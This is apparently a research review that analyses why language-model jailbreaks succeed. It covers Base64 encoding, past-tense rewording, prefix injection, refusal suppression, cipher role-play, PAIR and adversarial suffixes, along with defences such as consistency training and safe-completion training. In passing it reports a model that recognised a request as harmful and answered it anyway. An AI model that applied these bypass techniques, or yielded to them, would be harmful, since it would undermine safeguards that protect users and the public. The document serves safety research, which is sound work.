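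Wei and colleagues conclude that what a model has already written in its response influences whether it refuses. A model answering in plain English can begin with a stock refusal, but one answering in Base64 has to begin with fragments of encoded text, which its refusal examples probably never contained. Both the prompt and the start of the response are then outside the model's refusal training.

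The experiment cannot rule out a purely prompt-side explanation. The instruction to answer in code is part of the prompt, so the doubly encoded prompt may be further from the safety data than the other two. But this explanation depends entirely on distance from the safety data and includes no way to measure it.

Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization seems more natural without the restriction to prompts, since GPT-4's ability to write in Base64 extended further than its ability to refuse in it. On this reading, mismatched generalization can affect the response as well as the prompt, and it overlaps with output drift from the first token onwards.

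### What makes a prompt unfamiliar

Researchers often explain a jailbreak by calling the prompt "out of distribution", meaning that it is unlike the training data. If the only evidence for this is that the attack worked, the explanation is circular and no result could count against it. Outsiders can rarely check whether a prompt is unlike the training data, because the companies with the most widely used models do not publish their safety training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could therefore confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

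When the training data is unavailable, how strange a prompt looks is a poor guide to whether the data covered it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested adversarial suffixes, which look nothing like ordinary writing. Suffixes developed against another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Ordinary questions in the past tense succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o under the same judge. They suggest that developers had patched the known suffix attack. This is plausible, but they infer what was in the training data from the same result that the data is supposed to explain.

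An independent test of the coverage explanation has to control the safety data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) does this by comparing the weaknesses of pairs of models prompt by prompt. The correlation between weaknesses was 0.256 lower for two models from the same training run with different safety data than for two models from separate runs with the same safety data. So the choice of safety examples affects which prompts succeed, as that explanation requires.

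However, the effect came almost entirely from WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts. On jailbreaks written by people, models from the same run with different safety data matched slightly better than models from separate runs with the same safety data. Many weaknesses therefore seem to persist when the safety data changes, although the experiment compared only two sets of safety data, and the researchers decided to split the prompts by source after seeing the results.

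### A change of tense

It is hard to explain by unfamiliarity alone why ordinary rewording gets past refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. As judged by GPT-4, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88% for the reworded ones. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B with a system prompt that encouraged refusal.

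Repeated attempts account for only part of this. On GPT-4o, a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. If every request had been equally vulnerable, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, so the 12 requests on which every attempt failed must differ from the rest. The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, and less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the requests in this second group contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal whatever the tense.

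Past-tense questions are common in pretraining text and models understand them easily, but the safety data may lack examples of refusals to harmful questions in the past tense. The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat historical questions as more innocent.

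The second reason is only partly about coverage. Most questions about how people did things in the past are innocent, so a model reasonably learns to answer them. It then also answers the ones whose answers would serve as instructions today. The refusal has generalized, but the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer is in the wrong place.

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each with a refusal, and tested it on 50 others. They mixed the refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation:

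| Refusals in the training mix | Attack success | Refusal of harmless borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack weakened as predicted on requests that were not in the training set. But the models also refused many more harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from a general increase in refusals. The 2% mix provides the best evidence of a more specific effect, because attack success fell by two thirds while wrongful refusals rose by only three percentage points. The experiment did not include a comparison model trained on the same number of present-tense refusals, which would have shown how much the tense itself mattered.

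### Safety knowledge that the model does not use

A model may fail on an unfamiliar prompt because it does not recognize that the request is harmful, or because it recognizes the harm but does not refuse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They did their own refusal training on base models, mainly the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The larger of their two training sets had 5,000 plainly worded harmful instructions paired with short refusals, plus 30,000 helpful examples. Because they knew exactly what the refusal training contained, they could classify an attack as unfamiliar without first checking whether it worked.

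They then sampled *N* answers to each attack and counted the attack as a failure if a classifier judged at least one of them safe. Studies that use repeated sampling usually do the reverse and count an attack as a success if at least one answer is harmful. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its last column is for a model trained with Wang and colleagues' method. The single answers use the most probable token at each step.

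| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Popular jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Role-play about a secret cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Refusal training worked on the kind of request it covered and failed on the rest, but the model often produced a safe answer at least once in 64 tries. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned enough about safety in pretraining, but that refusal training does not reliably bring out that knowledge.

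The test is easy to pass. A model that gives harmful answers at random 90% of the time will almost certainly give at least one safe answer in 64 attempts. An irrelevant or muddled answer may also count as safe, and the classifier, not the model, picks out the good answer. The fall in the success rate therefore shows that the model gives safe answers some probability, but not that it has learned why they are better.

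For 16 of the 50 persuasive prompts (32%), all 64 answers were harmful. If every answer independently had a 92% chance of being harmful, this would happen for only about 0.5% of the prompts. The model almost never gives a safe answer to those 16 prompts, and sampling provides no sign that it has knowledge it isn't using.

#### Distance from the training data

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies what happens when a model trained on one kind of data meets another:

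$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

The error rate ε is the attack success rate here, *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of training and test prompts, and λ is the error that no amount of training would remove. More examples of the same kind can reduce the first term, but a large *d* can keep the error high.

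When Wang and colleagues plotted the model's internal activations, plain harmful requests clustered well apart from harmless ones. The unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with the harmless requests, away from the plain harmful ones. In two models trained by methods that act directly on activations, all the attacks were separate from the harmless requests, and those models also resisted the attacks better.

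This approach attempts to measure unfamiliarity independently of whether the attack succeeds, but it has limits. The bound is an upper limit on how large the error could be, so a large distance permits failure without implying it. The evidence consists of two-dimensional plots, with no measured distances. The activations also come from the same model that goes on to comply, so a prompt's activations may lie among the harmless ones because the model classifies the prompt as harmless, regardless of how far the prompt is from the safety data.

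The effect of adding more data of the same kind is easier to interpret. An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), compares training sets with 800 and 5,000 harmful instructions on several models. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the larger set reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 30.5% to 8.5%, but the success rate of the cipher role-play rose from 56.0% to 87.5%. Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. Training on more refusals of plain requests evidently did not teach the models to refuse the cipher role-play. The added refusals may not have caused the rise in its success rate, however, because the larger set also had twelve times as many helpful examples, which could have made the models more willing to follow any instruction.

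#### Training the model to reason about safety

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, that trains the model to think through each request before answering. They give GPT-4o a harmful instruction together with guidelines on how to reason, such as breaking the problem into steps and scoring each step for safety. GPT-4o writes the reasoning and a final answer, and other models filter out examples that ignore the guidelines or fail to refuse. They then remove the guidelines from the prompt and use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the instruction alone.

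Success rates fell on every attack, to zero for the cipher role-play and 44% for persuasion (last column of the table). The harmful instructions were the same as in ordinary refusal training, so the gain did not come from covering more kinds of prompt.

The most direct evidence that a model can fail to use what it knows comes from a partial version of the method, in which Wang and colleagues' model had learned to score its own reasoning but not to base its answer on the score. In one case it planned a harmful reply, described the plan as extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the reply anyway. Popular jailbreak templates succeeded 30.0% of the time after training on reasoning alone, barely less than the 31.5% after training on ordinary refusals. Adding the scores reduced the rate to 11.0%, and also requiring the answer to follow from them reduced it to 4.5%.

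Wang and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising its prompts. Before each query, they added a reminder to stay alert to safety even in fictional settings. The reminder made no difference for the 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary refusal training, and the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The model trained to reason had learned to use the reminder, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 14%.

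The knowledge may not all come from pretraining, though. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the smaller model could have picked up GPT-4o's judgement along with the habit of reasoning before answering. When Wang and colleagues used a weaker reasoning model as the teacher, with the same basic guidelines, past-tense attacks succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary refusal training. More detailed guidelines brought the figure down to 34%. If the smaller model already had all the knowledge it needed, the choice of teacher should have mattered less.

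Methods other than reasoning training can also extend refusals to unfamiliar prompts. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two methods that act on activations held the success rate of persuasion attacks to 4% or less, compared with 26% for reasoning training and 32% for the original model.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a related method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI includes the text of its safety policies in the prompts while the model generates training examples, and the model's reasoning refers to them. OpenAI then removes the policies from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the policies.

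In OpenAI's published example, o1 receives a request in ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 usually could not follow. The model decodes it in its reasoning, finds that the user wants help hiding from the police, consults the policy and refuses. Decoding may explain the refusal, because it puts the request into the response prefix in plain words, where refusals learned on plain requests can apply to it. A prefix the model writes can therefore help restore a refusal, though it can also undermine one.

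OpenAI's announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" but gives no separate figures for unfamiliar prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got less encouraging results when they tested o1-preview, an early model in the series. Past-tense questions raised the attack success rate from 2% to 78% over 20 attempts according to the GPT-4 judge, and to 50% according to a second judge. Many of the answers were less specific than those of older models and would have been less useful to an attacker.

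According to summaries of its reasoning, o1-preview often identified the request as potentially harmful but still answered because the question was about history. Once a model decodes a ciphered request, it has a prompt that the policy plainly forbids. A past-tense question is still borderline after the model has reasoned about it, so more reasoning helps only if the model judges the case correctly.

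### Jailbreaks as a failure of invariance

Another way to describe these failures makes no mention of what the training data contained. A model that refuses a plain request should also refuse the same request in a disguise. If *w* is any change to the prompt that leaves the request itself the same, the model's responses should satisfy

$$p(y \mid w(x)) \approx p(y \mid x)$$

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, group jailbreaks with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has mentioned. In both cases the model behaves well when asked directly, but an irrelevant cue in the prompt changes its answer.

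This view suggests a way to train models without writing new refusals. Irpan and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered when they were disguised, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to each disguised request with its own refusal of the plain version. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, attack success on one set of harmful requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones, so the result does not show how well the model would resist an entirely new kind of jailbreak. The model also became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful.

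A second version of the method trained the model's internal activations on the disguised prompt to match those on the plain one. Averaged over two test sets, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time with this version, compared with 5.7% for training on responses. But it reduced helpfulness much less, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless look-alikes instead of 75.5%.

The comparison bears on Wang and colleagues' argument about distance. In a sycophancy experiment on a smaller model, Irpan and colleagues found that training on responses made the model's behaviour more consistent but pushed its activations for plain and altered prompts further apart. A model can evidently learn to respond to two prompts in the same way without its representations of them becoming more similar. If the same holds for jailbreaks, the distance between activations does not reliably predict whether a refusal will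 carry over.

Consistency training depends on the model already responding well to the plain request. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model that answers the plain request harmfully would learn to do so consistently, and they filtered their data to prevent this. Someone also has to decide which changes leave the meaning of a request intact. Encoding a request does not alter its meaning, since decoding recovers the original exactly. But a change of tense may turn a request for instructions into a question about history, so a model trained to ignore tense altogether would refuse some questions it should answer.

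Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests using role-play, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests. Some of these disguises may work because safety training never covered them, and others because they give the model a competing reason to comply. Consistency training uses the same target in either case, so its success does not show why a disguise worked.

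## Competing objectives

Some jailbreaks ask openly for something harmful in plain English, so both the wording and the topic are familiar. They also contain an instruction that conflicts with refusing, such as a rule against apologizing. According to the competing objectives explanation, refusal training still applies to these prompts, but other goals from training outweigh it.

Wei and colleagues say that a jailbreak that exploits competing objectives forces the model to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal that pretraining and instruction training strongly discourage.

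### Two pulls against refusal

Instruction training and pretraining both work against refusal. During instruction training, developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions, so models learn to follow requests about wording, length and format. Pretraining favours text that would plausibly come next, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows a cheerful promise to help.

Wei and colleagues' two main attacks exploit both the model's tendency to follow instructions and its tendency to continue text plausibly. Prefix injection tells the model to open with an agreeable phrase, which makes the rest of the answer a plausible continuation. Refusal suppression sets rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals. Following these rules makes the tokens that open a refusal less likely, and once the model has begun some other way, answering is again the more plausible continuation.

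The second pull, like output drift, depends on the response prefix. But in the output drift explanation, the model never learned to prefer stopping after a harmful opening, while in the competing objectives explanation, it may have learned that preference too weakly.

### Reward and the reference model

The standard objective for RLHF has one term for the reward and another that holds the model close to an earlier version of itself. For a prompt *x*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

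$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response *y*, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text like its training text. The penalty also stops the trained model from narrowing to a few high-scoring answers.

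The model that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that all refusals earn the same reward and all compliant answers earn the same lower reward, with a gap of Δ*r*. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}{\pi^*(\text{comply})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply})}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\right)$$

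If β is 0.1 and the reward gap is 1, the last factor is $e^{10}$, so training multiplies the odds of refusal by about 22,000. The result still depends on the odds under the reference model:

| Refusal to compliance, reference model | Refusal to compliance, after training | Share of compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 22 to 1 | 4% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 45 | 98% |

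In the last row, the prompt makes compliance a million times as likely as refusal under the reference model. After training, compliance is still about 45 times as likely.

In this example, the reward generalizes perfectly because it favours refusal by the same margin for every prompt. Under mismatched generalization, the margin would shrink on an unfamiliar prompt. If it fell to zero, training would leave the reference model's odds unchanged. More varied safety data could restore a missing margin, but in the last row of the table the margin is already at its full value.

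In that row, halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 485 million and makes refusal 485 times as likely as compliance. However, the weaker penalty also lets the model move further into text where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

The formula also applies to unfinished responses. If stopping partway earned 1 more unit of reward than finishing, the ideal model would multiply the odds of stopping by 22,000 after any harmful prefix. The shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured suggests that real training falls far short of this ideal, or that stopping late earns little extra reward.

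### How far the formula fits real training

The million-to-one ratio is an assumption, and no training run reaches the exact optimum. The reference model has usually had some refusal training, so its odds of refusing a plain request may be much better than even. Part of the conflict may also lie within the reward, whereas the example places all of it between the reward and the reference model. People like helpful answers, so a reward model trained on their rankings may score refusal above compliance by a smaller margin when a request sounds legitimate.

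Wei and colleagues were referring to the training objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. It penalized divergence from the base model and included a term for performance on pretraining text, so safety competed with pretraining even during safety training. They suggested that a full solution might require building human values into pretraining itself.

Some newer methods omit the penalty for distance from a reference model. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning (RL) system for language models, leaves it out of its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in this. The starting model may still influence the result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that on-policy RL tends towards solutions close to the original model, even when many others would solve the new task equally well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's resistance to forgetting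 to its on-policy data rather than to the penalty. If the same holds for safety training, the objectives would still compete without the penalty, but there would be no β from which to calculate the strength of that competition.

### Testing the two pulls

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested both attacks on the 32 requests they used in the encoding experiment. They compared each attack with a control prompt that kept its form but should have lacked its effect. For prefix injection, the control asked for a neutral greeting instead of a compliant opening. For refusal suppression, it turned the rules around so that they encouraged the wording of a refusal. These are the shares of requests that got on-topic answers:

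| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Rules inverted | 0% | 0% |

The controls help separate the effects of the competing objectives. A compliant opening and a neutral greeting both require the model to follow an instruction about wording, so any difference in their effects should come mainly from what plausibly follows each phrase. The two sets of rules give the model different instructions, so comparing them tests instruction following more directly.

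These percentages come from small counts. For GPT-4, 22% against 6% is seven requests against two, and 25% against 0% is eight against none. By Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the first about 15% of the time, and one at least as large as the second about 0.5% of the time. The evidence is therefore considerably stronger for the instruction pull than for the continuation pull.

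Claude v1.3 never complied when asked to begin with a compliant opening. The conflict therefore need not end in compliance, even in a 2023 model that had gone through both pretraining and instruction training. This result is still consistent with the explanation, since Claude's tendency to refuse may have been stronger or the opening's effect weaker.

The formula also predicts that several weak pulls can succeed together, because their effects multiply if each separately reduces the reference model's odds of refusing. When Wei and colleagues combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64, the success rate was 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3, higher than for any of the three alone. However, Base64 may also have taken the prompts outside the models' refusal training, so the increase may not be due to competing objectives alone.

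### Heads that favour continuation and heads that favour safety

If two trained tendencies compete, researchers may be able to find the parts of the model responsible for each. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for these parts among attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It studies Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under an attack that resembles prefilling. The attack moves a short phrase inviting continuation from inside the user's turn to just after it.

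Deng and colleagues ran each model on the ordinary prompt and on the jailbreak. They swapped the activations of one head at a time between the two runs and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Most heads made little difference. They then switched off the most influential heads one by one. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often without it.

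Next, they made the heads' outputs stronger. The table gives attack success rates for the Llama model on three standard sets of harmful requests, with the outputs of three heads multiplied by five:

| Requests | Unmodified model | Stronger safety heads | Stronger continuation heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

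These interventions show that a few heads can strongly affect the outcome in either direction, but not that the two groups came from different training objectives. Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on attack success, so it is unsurprising that strengthening them changed it in the expected direction. Most behaviours with two possible outcomes probably have some components that favour each. Comparing the same heads before and after safety training would better test where the competition comes from.

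The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to accept harmful instructions and reject harmless ones, which separates judging harm from refusing. With its safety head switched off, the Llama model correctly identified only 51.5% of harmful instructions, down from 89.0%. In the Qwen model, switching the head off made no difference, but making it five times stronger reduced the figure from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused even when the task required it to accept. So in the Llama model, recognizing harm may be part of what competes with continuation, and that involves understanding the request as well as choosing between goals.

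Deng and colleagues then built a defence that adds the effect of stronger safety heads to the model's next-token scores and subtracts the effect of stronger continuation heads. On JailbreakBench, attack success against the Qwen model fell from 36% to 9%. With randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 30%, so the gain depended on which heads they chose.

The defence also lowered the Qwen model's score on a test of instruction following from 72.5 to 61.6. Much of that loss came from the procedure itself, since applying it to random heads lowered the score to 65.1. When Deng and colleagues trained a copy of the model to imitate the defended one, the copy scored 71.9 and the attack succeeded only 8% of the time. At least for this attack, the model could resist much better while following ordinary instructions almost as well as before. The experiments cover two small models and one type of attack,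 and Deng and colleagues have not tested whether the same heads matter for personas or adversarial suffixes.

### One penalty for helpful and harmful requests

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that the RLHF objective's penalty for departing from the reference model suits helpfulness but works against safety. For an ordinary request, the reference model's answers are a good starting point, and staying close to them preserves the model's abilities. For a harmful request, many of those answers are what safety training should remove, but the standard objective applies the same penalty.

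Their argument divides each prompt into a concept, such as a particular crime, and a query, which is the way of asking about it. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, while the query changes only their probabilities. An attacker who keeps the concept and changes the query can therefore move probability towards harmful responses that training left possible. They prove that an attacker who can shift the output probabilities by a distance ε will find a jailbreak with probability at least

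$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. $a_\varepsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and the share of possible responses that are harmful. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training concentrates models in the region where the attacker cannot succeed.

The paper's claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable depends on its assumptions. If training concentrated models strongly enough in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ would be so large that the bound would fall to zero or below and become uninformative. The definition of a jailbreak is also broad, requiring only that the total probability of harmful responses exceed a small threshold.

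With the penalty, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential, which is never zero, so any response that is possible under the reference model remains possible after training. This alone means little, because language models give almost every string of tokens some probability. But the worked example shows that if the reference model favours complying strongly enough, the trained model can still favour it despite a large reward for refusing.

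Su and colleagues' remedy is to change what the reference model sees. When the prompt is harmful, the reference model receives a safer version, $x_s$, while the model in training still receives the original. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the experiments, $x_s$ was the original request preceded by a short reminder about ethical standards. If the reminder raised the reference model's odds of refusing from one in a million to one in a thousand, the trained model in the worked example would go from complying 98% of the time to refusing 96% of the time.

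The measured improvement was smaller. Su and colleagues applied the change to DPO, which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model, and tested it on eleven kinds of harmful prompt, including plain requests. The average attack success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 28.40% to 20.89% on part of AdvBench. A score for general helpfulness also fell, from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

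These figures are for the best of four reminders. With the least effective one, the rates were 41.90% and 28.98%, almost the same as with ordinary DPO. When Su and colleagues added the best reminder to every prompt, including harmless ones, the rates rose to 43.27% and 31.54%, which fits their claim that harmful and harmless requests need different treatment. The results suggest the reference model contributes to the problem, but most attacks that worked before the change still worked after it. Either the reminders changed the reference model's behavior only a little, or much of the weakness comes from something else.

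### Can any jailbreak count as a lost competition?

The main objection to competing objectives is that it seems to fit every jailbreak. If a model complied, something must have outweighed its tendency to refuse. Rearranging the formula for the optimum makes the objection precise:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For practically any trained model and any reference model, this equation gives a reward under which the trained model is optimal, a relationship on which Rafailov and colleagues built DPO. The equation therefore fits a model that never refuses as well as one that always does. To explain a particular failure, researchers need evidence other than the attack's success for the size of the reward gap or the influence of the reference model.

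With an open model, researchers could measure the reference model's pull directly. If the reference model is as likely to refuse the jailbreak as the plain request, but the trained model refuses only the plain request, a stronger pull from the reference model cannot be why the jailbreak works. It would also count against the competing objectives explanation if weakening or reversing the conflicting instruction made no difference. In Wei and colleagues' refusal suppression attack on GPT-4, such a change did make a difference.

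Competing objectives can also explain a failed refusal only if the model registers the harm, because otherwise the prompt never activates the safety goal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B do so. They subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones at two positions. The difference at the end of the user's instruction gave a signal for recognizing harm, and the difference just after the instruction gave a signal for refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides causal evidence that these signals are distinct. Strengthening the harm signal can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

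Chua and colleagues compared successful prompts from three attacks:

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona attack shows the pattern that competing objectives predicts, in which the model recognizes the harm but refusal weakens. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also cites earlier findings that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the judgement of harm. The request disguised as code closely resembled a harmless prompt on both signals, so mismatched generalization better explains how that answer began. PAIR fits neither pattern neatly. The model complied even though the refusal signal was present, so whatever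 that signal measures isn't enough to produce a refusal.

The signals are a limited test because Chua and colleagues derived them from plain requests, and a model might represent the harm in a disguised request differently. During the answer, all three attacks produced some harm signal. The persona attack and PAIR also produced a strong refusal signal, but Chua and colleagues think it came too late to change the response. An attack can therefore begin with the model failing to recognize harm, then continue as a conflict between the harm it has recognized and the most plausible way to continue the text.

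Chua and colleagues also trained the models so that harmful prompts and answers would activate both signals together. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 for the Llama model and 4.75 for the Qwen model, and the models refused no more harmless requests than before. The training keeps the model close to its original version only on harmless prompts, a separation that Su and colleagues' argument implies is needed. But the method changes several things at once, so the results don't show how much this separation contributed.

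### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

Developers can also try to reduce the conflict by changing what they reward. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent a prompt seemed to show. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts that asked for the same technical information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more suspicious one.

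Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the RL stage, each response gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

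$$r=h\cdot s$$

A seriously harmful answer gets no reward, however useful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful alternative, so the model can get a high reward without giving the user everything they asked for.

To see how this changes the competition, suppose a harmful answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a safe overview has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. In the penalized objective with β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the overview against the harmful answer by about 400, but the odds of the bare refusal against it by only 2.7. The reward works well when a useful safe answer exists, but it can also let helpfulness make up for a minor violation. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 would get a higher reward than the bare refusal.

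Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other on clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

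People who compared the two versions rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can become more helpful on sensitive topics without becoming less safe.

The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of what safe-completion training achieved.

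*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how other researchers have also moved from bare refusals towards constructive answers. Its own method changes how the model explains itself and what alternatives it offers, but not which requests it refuses.

If competing objectives explain why refusal suppression works, safe-completion training should weaken the attack, because a model told not to apologize can still give a safe overview. The training should weaken prefix injection less, because opening with a promise to help makes a harmful answer more plausible as well as a safe one. Yuan and colleagues' comparisons used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so they do not test either prediction.

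## Personas, adversarial suffixes and other attacks that fit several explanations

Personas and adversarial suffixes can each fit more than one explanation. A persona contains instructions that conflict with refusing, but it may also be a kind of prompt that safety training missed. A suffix is unfamiliar text, but it is also found by an automated search for text that makes the model begin its reply by complying. A fix that works doesn't settle which explanation is right, because training can stop an attack without changing what caused it.

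### Starting and continuing

The probability of a harmful answer is the chance of starting to comply times the chance of continuing, so a repair can reduce either factor. Some invented numbers show the effects:

| Case | Chance of starting | Chance of continuing | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| Unfamiliar prompt | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Unfamiliar prompt, after recovery training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
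| Plain request with a prefilled opening | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prefilled opening, after recovery training | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The unfamiliar prompt works by raising the model's chance of starting to comply from 1% to 60%. Recovery training leaves that 60% unchanged but reduces the chance of harm from 57% to 3%. Someone who saw only this improvement might wrongly conclude that the attack had worked through output drift. Training on more varied prompts could also have stopped the attack, by bringing the chance of starting to comply back down to 1%.

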